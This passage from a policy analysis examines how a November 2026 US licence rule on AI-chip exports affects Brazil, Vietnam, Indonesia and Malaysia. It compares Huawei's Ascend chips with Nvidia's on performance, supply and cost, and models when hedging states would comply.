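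The agreement takes effect 90 days after both sides complete their legal procedures, which in Indonesia include consulting the House of Representatives. It is unclear whether Indonesia had completed them by early December 2026. Signing did not exempt Malaysia or Indonesia from the licence requirement. BIS put both on its November list even though they had promised in writing to align with American export controls. BIS might reply that an agreement not yet in force does not protect any chips, but opponents of ratification can now question what the promise achieved.

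### Brazil

Brazil signed neither a trade agreement of this kind nor the Pax Silica declaration. It is also the only country on the November list outside South-east Asia, where the best-known diversion cases took place. Of the six hedging states, Brazil is probably the most obvious candidate for a country driven away by chip conditions.

#### A sovereignty policy built on imported chips

The government of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, of the left-wing Workers' Party, has made digital sovereignty an explicit aim, which in practice means keeping public data and some computing capacity under Brazilian control. A national AI plan announced in 2024 set aside about R$23 billion over several years and included a supercomputer and cloud services run by state companies.

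*Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips* (Aragon, 2026) traces Brazil's ambition to command computing technology to the National Informatics Policy of 1984, which treated that command as part of national development. Later governments opened the market and changed their industrial priorities. The state chip company Ceitec shows how erratic the policy became. Jair Bolsonaro's government authorised its dissolution in December 2020, and 110 employees left between February and August 2021. Lula allowed it to resume operations in November 2023, but that decision could not by itself replace the engineers it had lost.

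Brazil's science ministry said in December 2025 that the country imported more than 85% of the chips it used. That figure covers every kind of chip, including simple ones for cars and appliances. Brazil has no domestic producer of the advanced processors used in AI data centres.

Brazil has meanwhile been trying to attract data centres through a tax regime called Redata. The government's September 2025 design suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment and required operators to make at least a tenth of their processing capacity available to the Brazilian market. Chips and servers are the largest expense in an AI data centre, so a scheme meant to strengthen Brazil's digital independence also makes American hardware cheaper to import. Attracting data centres and strengthening independence were compatible aims as long as anyone in Brazil could buy the hardware.

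The planned federal supercomputer has the same weakness. Queiroz reports that the science ministry and its National Laboratory for Scientific Computing intend to spend about R$1 billion, roughly $200 million, on AI computing capacity, and that meeting the performance requirements could take thousands of advanced chips. If two-thirds of the money went to eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it would buy about 330 servers with some 2,700 chips.

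Under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, a purchase of 2,700 H100s would have used about a twentieth of Brazil's basic allowance for 2025–27, and BIS would have presumed approval. Under the November 2026 rule, the laboratory may need a licence even though it is a public institution, and Brazil has no published allowance. Queiroz adds that BIS neither mentioned the project nor ordered anyone to suspend it, and that whether the laboratory needs a licence depends on which processors it chooses.

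#### What the listing changes

Because American-owned buyers are exempt from the new licence, the listing puts Brazilian-owned companies at a disadvantage in their own country. Aragon calls the result a technological border running through the Brazilian market, and the policy a new technological colonialism. But he also says the policy is not a general embargo, and that there is no proof yet that it has stopped research or led anyone to cancel an investment.

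According to Aragon, BIS may consider how far the buyer's country cooperates with American export enforcement when reviewing an application. If it does this in practice, a Brazilian start-up's access to chips could depend partly on how its government responds to requests from American investigators. That would give governments a reason to comply that BIS's summary of the rule does not mention. It would also strengthen the dependence objection, since the company cannot control its government's conduct.

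Trump has threatened to penalise companies that build data centres abroad, so even the exemption for American-owned buyers is less secure than it looks. The American operator Equinix announced expansions in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro in 2026 (Galão, *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump*, 2026). If Trump carried out the threat, Brazil could lose the one group of buyers that BIS had decided not to obstruct.

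Igor Lucena, an economist at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, thinks the listing may be one of the harshest sanctions the United States has ever imposed on Brazil. This seems exaggerated for a licence requirement that had been in force for less than three weeks by early December, especially compared with the previous year's tariffs. He argues more plausibly that without the best chips, Brazil would have to settle for AI systems of low or medium complexity, because it cannot make such chips or easily buy equivalents elsewhere.

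#### A quarrel that began with tariffs

In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods in a dispute that did not involve AI chips. He complained about the prosecution of his ally Bolsonaro, who was on trial for plotting a coup, and about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. The tariff took effect in August with many exceptions, and in November Trump lifted the extra duty on coffee, beef and other foods.

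The United States imposed new tariffs on Brazil in 2026. Talks that began in September produced no result, and Brazil asked the World Trade Organization to set up an investigation. Washington blocked the request on 24 November, but Galão explains that it cannot block a second one, which Brazil was expected to make in December.

Lula won another term in late October 2026, defeating Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, in the second round. Trump called the election "rigged" and a disgrace, but said he had not taken sides and got on well with Lula. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that Washington had any part in a trip Flávio Bolsonaro made to the United States after the vote. About three weeks of relative calm followed. Then, within a few days, BIS listed Brazil, Brazil went to the WTO, and Trump said he had told the Philippines to stop buying Brazilian food.

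Lula therefore faced no imminent election when BIS listed Brazil, and had just beaten an opponent with close ties to Trump. He had less to gain from a public fight than in September, and less to fear from looking conciliatory. The government's first known response was cautious. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that on 17 November the government was assessing the effect on Brazil. By the next day, Malaysian and Singaporean ministers were seeking arrangements with Washington. Brazil's WTO complaint concerned tariffs, and a complaint about chips would face the WTO's national security exception.

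#### Why BIS listed Brazil

Galão reports in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump* (2026) that Lucena attributes the listing to earlier US discontent with Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and Lula's repeated criticism of the Trump administration. If Lucena is right, Brazil's distance from Washington led to the chip conditions, rather than the reverse.

The lack of published evidence against any Brazilian company fits this reading, but political dislike cannot explain the whole list, because BIS also named Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica. Events in Washington explain the timing. C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) reports that the measure gained momentum after the scandal over Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and while the commerce secretary was facing criticism over chip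 exports to China. BIS may have chosen Brazil because it expected smugglers to move there once smuggling through South-east Asia became harder. Without the evidence BIS relied on, nobody outside the government can say how much politics contributed.

#### Pushed away or already distant

Brazil was already distant from the United States before chip conditions applied, so the conditions cannot have caused that distance. Brazil was a founding member of BRICS, stayed out of Pax Silica and quarrelled with Washington over tariffs while its own companies could still buy American chips without a country licence.

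India, like Brazil, belongs to BRICS and faced a 50% tariff from August 2025, but within seven months it had negotiated a lower rate and joined Pax Silica. Neither country's own companies needed a chip licence at the time, so something else must explain the difference. It may be India's border dispute with China, or that Trump's demands on Brazil concerned its courts and a former president, and Lula could hardly give way on those.

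The chip conditions may yet push Brazil further away. Brazil would deal more with other suppliers under both explanations, so a new contract with a Chinese company would do little to show which is right. More specific evidence could distinguish between them.

| Evidence | If chip conditions are pushing Brazil away | If other disputes or interests are |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Purchasing plans change after 19 November 2026 | Changes continue a trend from 2025 or earlier |
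| Scope | The shift is mostly in AI computing | Trade, telecoms and defence shift too |
| Ownership | Brazilian-owned operators change suppliers much more than American-owned ones in Brazil | The two groups change by similar amounts |
| Licences | Buyers return to American chips once approvals become quick | Buyers stay away even with quick approvals |

The comparison by ownership is the most informative because both groups operate under the same Brazilian government and tariffs, but only one needs the new licence. Researchers would have to compare changes rather than levels, since American companies prefer American suppliers anyway. They would also have to watch for a general settlement with Washington, which could lower tariffs and speed up licences at the same time, making it impossible to separate their effects.

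The answer may come sooner from the supercomputer purchase. If the laboratory rewrites its specifications to allow processors that need no American licence, and officials cite the November rule as their reason, the chip conditions will have changed a Brazilian decision that the tariffs had not. If the laboratory applies for a licence and waits, Brazil will be complying with American conditions during a trade war, which would be good evidence that its government can treat the two disputes separately.

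## Other sources of compute: Vietnam, Indonesia and the Chinese offer

A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to avoid the American licence would most likely get its chips from Huawei, the electronics company that designs China's leading AI chips. What Huawei can offer largely determines the value of the best alternative (W in the compliance inequality), and therefore how much Washington can ask in return for American chips.

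### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's strongest AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers, a format that companies use mainly to run trained models.

The gap is narrower after adjusting for price. Epoch assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. At those prices, a dollar spent on Nvidia buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic but the same memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads stored data. A language model rereads its parameters for every word or part of a word it produces, so bandwidth often limits how fast it answers. A chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory can therefore run a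 chatbot at a reasonable price. But Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If $20,000 was the old price, Nvidia also offers more bandwidth per dollar.

Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch thinks customers get less out of an Ascend chip than its specifications suggest, because Huawei's programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call the Huawei ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released Ascend versions of several of its own programming tools in September 2026. Each view may be right for some buyers. A ministry that wants to run a DeepSeek model can use the work DeepSeek's engineers have already done, while a start-up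 in São Paulo with years of code written for Nvidia chips would have to adapt that code.

Training a leading model is harder than running one. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals still train largely on Nvidia chips, then use more domestic chips to run the trained models. That may be changing, since Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Still, a foreign buyer training a leading model on Chinese chips would be attempting something that China's best engineers mostly do on American hardware.

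Ascend chips also use more electricity for the same work. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of rooftop cooling equipment at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate that its four AI buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Three of the buildings were operating in November, with estimated computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. If the buildings are of similar size, each H100's worth of computing takes about 2.6 kilowatts, roughly twice what a server needs per H100. This figure is rough because the 90% confidence interval for the computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Still, needing twice the electricity would matter in Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 partly because of their demand for power.

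### How many chips Huawei can export

Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million much faster ones. Because the chips differ so much, the table counts them in H100 equivalents.

| Computing power | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 |
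| Basic allowance for one middle-tier country, 2025–27, under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule | 49,900 |
| One-twentieth of Huawei's output in 2026 | 44,000 |
| Huawei's bid to supply Egypt, August 2026 | About 1,000–1,500 |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei exported 5% of its chips, all its foreign customers together would get less computing power than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Malaysia alone under ordinary licences. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Cottier and Bye estimate that it is about 7% as large as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

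Estimates of Chinese production have been wrong before. In 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, as Zafar reports in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Epoch later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000, many of them with foreign components it had stockpiled or smuggled. The Council on Foreign Relations sees a wider gap between Huawei and Nvidia than Epoch does, and argues that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 total. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, is closer to Epoch, equating 750,000 of Huawei's new 950PR chips with less than a week of American production,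 adjusted for quality.

Huawei's main bottleneck is the fast memory beside the processor, which South Korean and American companies are not allowed to sell to China. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign memory in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei plans to launch two new chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), but Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Chinese alternative open to a hedging state may therefore improve every year and still fall further behind the American chips it would give up.

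Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a new data centre, about half as many as Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has shelved its global rollout for this reason. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said the company supplies a limited number of foreign customers but has no plans to expand abroad yet. Xu also said that Chinese chips are weaker than imported ones but that their supply is guaranteed, an assurance that is much more credible for buyers in China than for buyers in Indonesia.

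Huawei can still make a few prominent deals despite the shortage. In August 2026 it bid to supply Egypt with 2,008 Ascend chips, as Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. That is a little over a thousandth of Huawei's annual output. The State Department responded by assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Huawei's small bid therefore got Egypt a better American offer, or at least the prospect of one. A Chinese alternative can strengthen a buyer's bargaining position even if Huawei could never equip the buyer's whole industry.

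### American warnings and Malaysia's Huawei projects

A government that buys Huawei's Ascend chips also risks trouble with Washington. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS said that using the chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It then softened this to a warning about the risks. The legal argument is that Huawei probably obtained the chips through a violation, because their production relied on American technology without a licence, and American law forbids people to knowingly use or trade goods involved in such a violation.

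The components of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, help explain the BIS position. Epoch cites a teardown that found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Newer Huawei chips rely more on Chinese factories, but those factories also use American equipment.

Within a week of this warning, on 19 May, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to deploy Huawei's AI servers at national scale. A private company, Skyvast, was to run the project, which would have 3,000 units of Huawei hardware by 2026 and use a DeepSeek model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly cited the announcement as proof that a complete Chinese AI system had arrived abroad.

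Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation. The trade ministry then said that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. On 21 May China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the American measures, so in theory the United States could penalise a Malaysian company for using the chips and China could penalise it for refusing them.

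Malaysia's retreat is good evidence that American pressure could stop a government from publicly backing a Huawei project. It is weaker evidence about the effect of chip access in particular, because Malaysia was also negotiating over tariffs. The project may also have been less advanced than the announcement suggested, in which case the government gave up little by disowning it.

Sixteen months later, Malaysia was considering Huawei again. It was seriously evaluating Huawei hardware for a RM2 billion ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The chip under evaluation was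 the 910C, one of the models BIS had warned about, according to Stan's (2026) *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*.

Wang (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that Malaysia's government had not announced a supplier in September and that the number of chips was unclear. If half the budget went on chips at $20,000 each, it would buy about 12,000, less than 1% of Huawei's output in 2026. Huawei could therefore fill the order despite its shortage if it or Beijing considered the deal important enough. If it chose Huawei, Malaysia would become the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Сизов (2026) reports in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that, according to a person familiar with the government's discussions, it regarded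 the choice as purely commercial.

Malaysian-owned companies could still buy Nvidia chips without an American licence at that time, so lost access cannot explain Malaysia's interest. The government may have wanted a lower price, something to bargain with, or insurance against losing access later, which would fit Kuik's account of hedging. The November 2026 rule then made the decision riskier, because BIS may be less willing to grant licences for a country that has just ignored its warning.

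Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* says South-east Asian governments face dilemmas over whose technology to adopt and how to keep restricted chips from being diverted. In principle, a government can treat the two separately by screening every Nvidia customer and also buying from Huawei. The American warning about Huawei's Ascend chips makes that harder, because Washington may treat buying them as an offence in itself.

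### Chinese customers

Chinese companies also matter to hedging states as customers. The industry estimates that half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. If tenants pay $100 a month for each kilowatt of space and power, a plausible price for the region, those 700 megawatts would bring in roughly $840 million a year.

Operators can earn much more from the same electricity if they also rent out the chips. One megawatt of space and power would bring in $1.2 million a year at that price. The 758 H100s it can run would bring in about $13 million a year if customers rented them around the clock at $2 an hour each. The operator has to pay for the chips out of this, but the comparison shows why it would try hard to keep a large AI tenant.

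American and Chinese policies both create this demand. American controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, and Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, Tom's Hardware reports. A Chinese company that wants to train on Nvidia chips therefore has a strong reason to rent them in Johor. Moolenaar describes Chinese companies building billion-dollar AI supercomputers in countries like Malaysia and using them remotely.

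These customers raise K, the burden of complying with American conditions, since an operator that complies may lose them. They raise W much less. They rent chips in Malaysia mainly because the chips are American, so an operator that rejected Washington's terms and lost its supply could not keep its AI tenants by offering them Huawei chips. Chinese companies that only need ordinary servers for shopping or video would probably stay. The income from AI tenants gives Malaysia a reason to resist the November rule without breaking with the United States.

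### Open-weight models and Chinese-led institutions

In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, described China's offer abroad as a "full-stack approach" that runs from chips and data centres to models and applications. The models are the easiest part for a foreign government to adopt because many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines.

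This takes only modest hardware. DeepSeek's main model of early 2025 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes if each is stored as an 8-bit number. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold the model and have about 350 gigabytes left over. A ministry could run a useful service for its staff on a few dozen of these servers, but it would need many more to serve a whole population.

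Once users have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody abroad can also switch it off, whereas users of Anthropic's hosted models were cut off from abroad in June 2026. They still depend on others for newer versions, and may have to check the model for Chinese censorship or security flaws.

A country's use of Chinese models is weak evidence of its alignment. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a 2025 version of its South-east Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. India's technology minister said in January 2025 that the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Singapore and India both later signed Pax Silica. Chinese models can also run on American chips, so a state that adopts them can still use American hardware.

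China also offers membership in institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025 and emphasized sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries. Singapore is listed as a member, but it is unclear which of the other five hedging states have joined.

At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI that put the United Nations at the centre of global governance, defended countries' right to regulate AI at home, and called for wider access for developing countries. Brazil, India and Indonesia supported it as full members. Malaysia and Vietnam attended the summit as partner countries but did not issue the statement. Singapore is not part of BRICS.

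None of this supplies chips. Endorsements also commit states to little. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March and a Chinese one in July, both without a vote. A BRICS statement therefore adds almost nothing to W unless a member follows it with hardware or money. China could change that by giving members of its organisation priority for Ascend chips, but Huawei's Chinese customers would then have to wait.

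### Vietnam

Vietnam has been subject to an American licence requirement for advanced chips longer than any of the other five states. It has stayed in the restricted country group D:1 even though in 2023 Vietnam and the United States raised their relations to the highest level in Vietnam's diplomatic ranking. Vietnamese leaders have asked Washington to remove the country from the restricted groups, and they regularly ask it to recognise Vietnam as a market economy in trade cases.

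Vietnam appeared close to leaving the restricted groups in February 2026, when, by its government's account, President Trump told the Communist Party leader, To Lam, that he would instruct the responsible agencies to take the country off the restricted lists. Nine months later, when the November rule took effect, Vietnam was still in D:1, one of the restricted groups. The promise may still lead to a rule, but so far it has not changed which Vietnamese buyers need a licence.

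#### Controls of its own

Vietnam had also done some of what Washington wanted. In October 2025 it issued a decree on strategic trade controls, which created a licensing system for goods with military uses that are exported, re-exported or shipped through Vietnam. American officials had long worried that Chinese companies used Vietnam to disguise where goods came from, and the 2025 tariff deal set a separate 40% rate for such transshipped products. A general control system could help Vietnam with both that complaint and its D:1 status.

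Like Malaysia's permit, the decree regulates the movement of goods, so it does not cover remote access. Because the decree is new and Vietnam has few AI chips, it is not yet clear how well officials would enforce it against a profitable smuggling route.

#### American chips under licence

The licence requirement has not kept American chips out of Vietnam. In April 2024 the Vietnamese technology company FPT announced a $200 million AI data centre with Nvidia, and that December Nvidia agreed with the government to open a research centre. FPT also put Nvidia chips in a data centre in Japan, where the restriction on Vietnam did not apply to its purchases. A company in a restricted country can own chips in a trusted one and use them over the internet. This suits businesses that need computing power quickly, but is less attractive to a ministry that wants to keep its data in the country.

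Other projects also depend on American approval. A consortium of Vietnamese companies and the Emirati company G42 proposed a data centre of about $2 billion in Ho Chi Minh City. G42's licence exemption applies in the UAE, so chips bound for Vietnam would still need a licence. The military-owned company Viettel began building Vietnam's first chip factory in January 2026, but it will make much simpler chips than AI processors.

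#### Chinese suppliers

For years, Vietnam was one of South-east Asia's most cautious buyers of Chinese telecoms equipment, largely because Vietnam and China have rival claims in the South China Sea. Its operators built their first 5G networks mainly with Ericsson and Nokia equipment. But Reuters reported that in 2025 Huawei and ZTE won several 5G contracts from Vietnamese operators, worth a total of tens of millions of dollars. Vietnam also became a BRICS partner country in June of that year.

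The contracts are weak evidence that US chip restrictions pushed Vietnam towards China. The licence requirement had been in force for more than a year before the contracts, and the new development in 2025 was the tariff dispute, in which the United States threatened Vietnam with a 46% rate in April and settled on 20%. Huawei may simply have offered the lowest price. Vietnam bought telecoms equipment, which Chinese suppliers can provide in quantity, and has placed no comparable order for Ascend chips.

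Vietnam's behaviour fits the inequality fairly well. Its best alternative to American chips is poor, so it has kept applying for licences and has built an export-control system. In telecoms, where China offers a good alternative, it has bought Chinese equipment. If the United States removes Vietnam from D:1, the volume of licence-free imports by Vietnamese-owned companies will show how much the licence requirement had been limiting their purchases.

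### Indonesia

Indonesia belongs to BRICS and has also promised, in its trade agreement with the United States, to align with American export controls. In July 2025 Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on countries that supported the "anti-American policies" of BRICS. About a week later, he announced the outline of the deal with Indonesia, which gave the country a lower tariff despite its BRICS membership.

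#### Data centres and the national AI plan

Indonesia has nearly 300 million people and requires some public data to be stored in the country, so its data centres depend less on foreign tenants than Malaysia's do. Most are around Jakarta, with a newer group on Batam, an island near Singapore. Microsoft opened a cloud region there in 2025 as part of a $1.7 billion investment in Indonesia. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also run cloud data centres in the country, and Huawei has trained tens of thousands of Indonesians in digital skills.

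Indonesia's government published a draft national AI roadmap in August 2025 that proposed a sovereign AI fund, possibly under the state investment agency Danantara. The roadmap focuses on uses such as health, education and public services, and on local talent and computing capacity. The telecoms company Indosat has developed Indonesian-language models with local partners and bought Nvidia hardware to run AI services. For many of the uses in the roadmap, the government could rent computing capacity from Microsoft or run an open-weight model on a small cluster.

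Indosat's case also shows how quickly a domestic AI project can raise questions about remote access. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, and that the customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The arrangement appears to have been legal at the time. At about 36,000 TPP per chip, the cluster has about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the November 2026 rule's threshold for serving Chinese companies. If INF Tech still uses most of the cluster, Indosat has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

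#### The response to the November rule

BIS listed Indonesia even though Indonesian officials had helped the FBI in the Megaspeed case. By early December, Indonesia's government does not appear to have offered American officials a way to check chips, as Singapore did, or proposed a chip register, as Malaysia did. Indonesian-owned buyers have less to lose from licensing delays than Malaysia's much larger industry, so the government may have seen less reason to hurry.

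Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres across South-east Asia. He thinks Malaysia will suffer most but that Indonesia and Thailand will also be affected (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also warned of damage to countries' reputations. These forecasts date from the days around the rule's release, when nobody yet had data on contracts cancelled because of it.

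Indonesia works with a wide range of partners and has shown little visible movement towards either the United States or China. It has not signed Pax Silica or announced a large Huawei chip order, and the Chinese cloud providers operating there arrived long before the rule. Evidence of a push towards China would require those providers to win new AI work that Indosat or another local company had planned to do with Nvidia chips.

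### Opinion in South-east Asia

Commentators often cite *The State of Southeast Asia*, an annual survey by the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, as a measure of alignment. It collected answers from about 2,000 people across 11 countries in early 2025, and from a similar number in early 2026. The respondents were researchers, officials, businesspeople, journalists and members of civil-society and international organisations, not a random sample of the public. One question was which power ASEAN, the region's main intergovernmental group, should choose if forced to align with China or the United States.

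| Respondents | Chose China, 2025 | Chose China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | About 72% | About 80% |
| Malaysia | About 71% | About 68% |
| Singapore | 47% | 66% |
| Regional average | About 48% | About 52% |

The rest chose the United States. Most Vietnamese respondents did so in both years. India and Brazil are outside the survey's region.

These results don't follow the pattern of chip policy. Malaysia was under the most pressure over chips in 2025, when it faced a draft American rule and introduced its permit, but its share choosing China fell slightly. Indonesia faced much less pressure, but its share rose by about eight percentage points. The largest swing towards China was in Singapore, whose government had just signed Pax Silica.

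Sampling error may explain the smaller changes. The average country had about 180 respondents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points in one year and ten points for a change between years. Only Singapore's swing clearly exceeds that. Part of that swing could still reflect a different mix of officials and businesspeople, because the institute did not interview the same people each time.

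The surveys could not isolate the effect of chip policy even with a perfect sample. Between the two rounds, Trump imposed tariffs on every country in the region, and the war in Gaza continued to damage America's reputation in Malaysia and Indonesia. The Diffusion Rule came out during the 2025 round and put all these countries in restricted tiers, leaving no unaffected country for comparison. The 2026 round took place about nine months before the November rule. The question was also about what ASEAN should do if forced to choose, and hedging states put most of their effort into avoiding that choice.

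A survey could test the effect directly by describing the November rule to a random half of its respondents before asking the question. The difference between the two groups' answers would show whether hearing about the chip conditions changed their preference, though the survey would still measure opinion rather than what a government buys.

### The value of the alternative

W varies so much by use that a single figure for a whole country is misleading. The table ranks the alternatives available to a hedging state in early December 2026 against new American chips that the state's companies or agencies would own.

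| Use | Best alternative | Value compared with American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | A large Ascend cluster, if Huawei would sell one | Very low |
| Renting AI chips to foreign companies | Ordinary data-centre business | Low |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a local language | Older Nvidia chips, rented computing power or a small Ascend cluster | Medium to high |
| Running models on sensitive government data | A small Ascend cluster or Nvidia chips already in the country | Medium to high |
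| Everyday business use | American-owned cloud data centres | High, but without local ownership |

The option in the last row also depends on the United States. A hospital in São Paulo that rents compute from Amazon avoids a licensing delay, but renting doesn't help a government that worries Washington might one day cut off service.

In the earlier example of a reliable promise and a firm threat, with a burden of 30, these differences can change the government's decision. If it wants to build a data-centre industry and its alternative is worth 10, compliance brings an expected gain of 0.6 × (100 − 10) = 54, which is more than the burden, so it complies. If it mainly wants to run models for its ministries and its alternative is worth 60, the expected gain is 0.6 × (100 − 60) = 24, which is less than the burden, so it refuses.

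That second result assumes that the Huawei order will arrive. If Huawei delivers with probability q, and the government would have nothing useful without the order, the alternative is worth only 60q. The government then refuses only if 0.6 × (100 − 60q) is less than 30, which requires q to be above about 83%. Chinese customers are ahead in the queue, so few governments could be that confident about a large order, though they could be more confident about a small one that Beijing wanted to show off.

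Huawei's chips therefore weaken American leverage most in small public projects, and hardly at all in the business of renting thousands of chips to other companies. Malaysia wants both the public projects and the rental business. If it buys a few thousand Ascend chips for government data and BIS still licenses Nvidia chips for Johor, other hedging states can do the same. If BIS starts refusing those licences, the Ascend purchase will have put the much larger rental business at risk.
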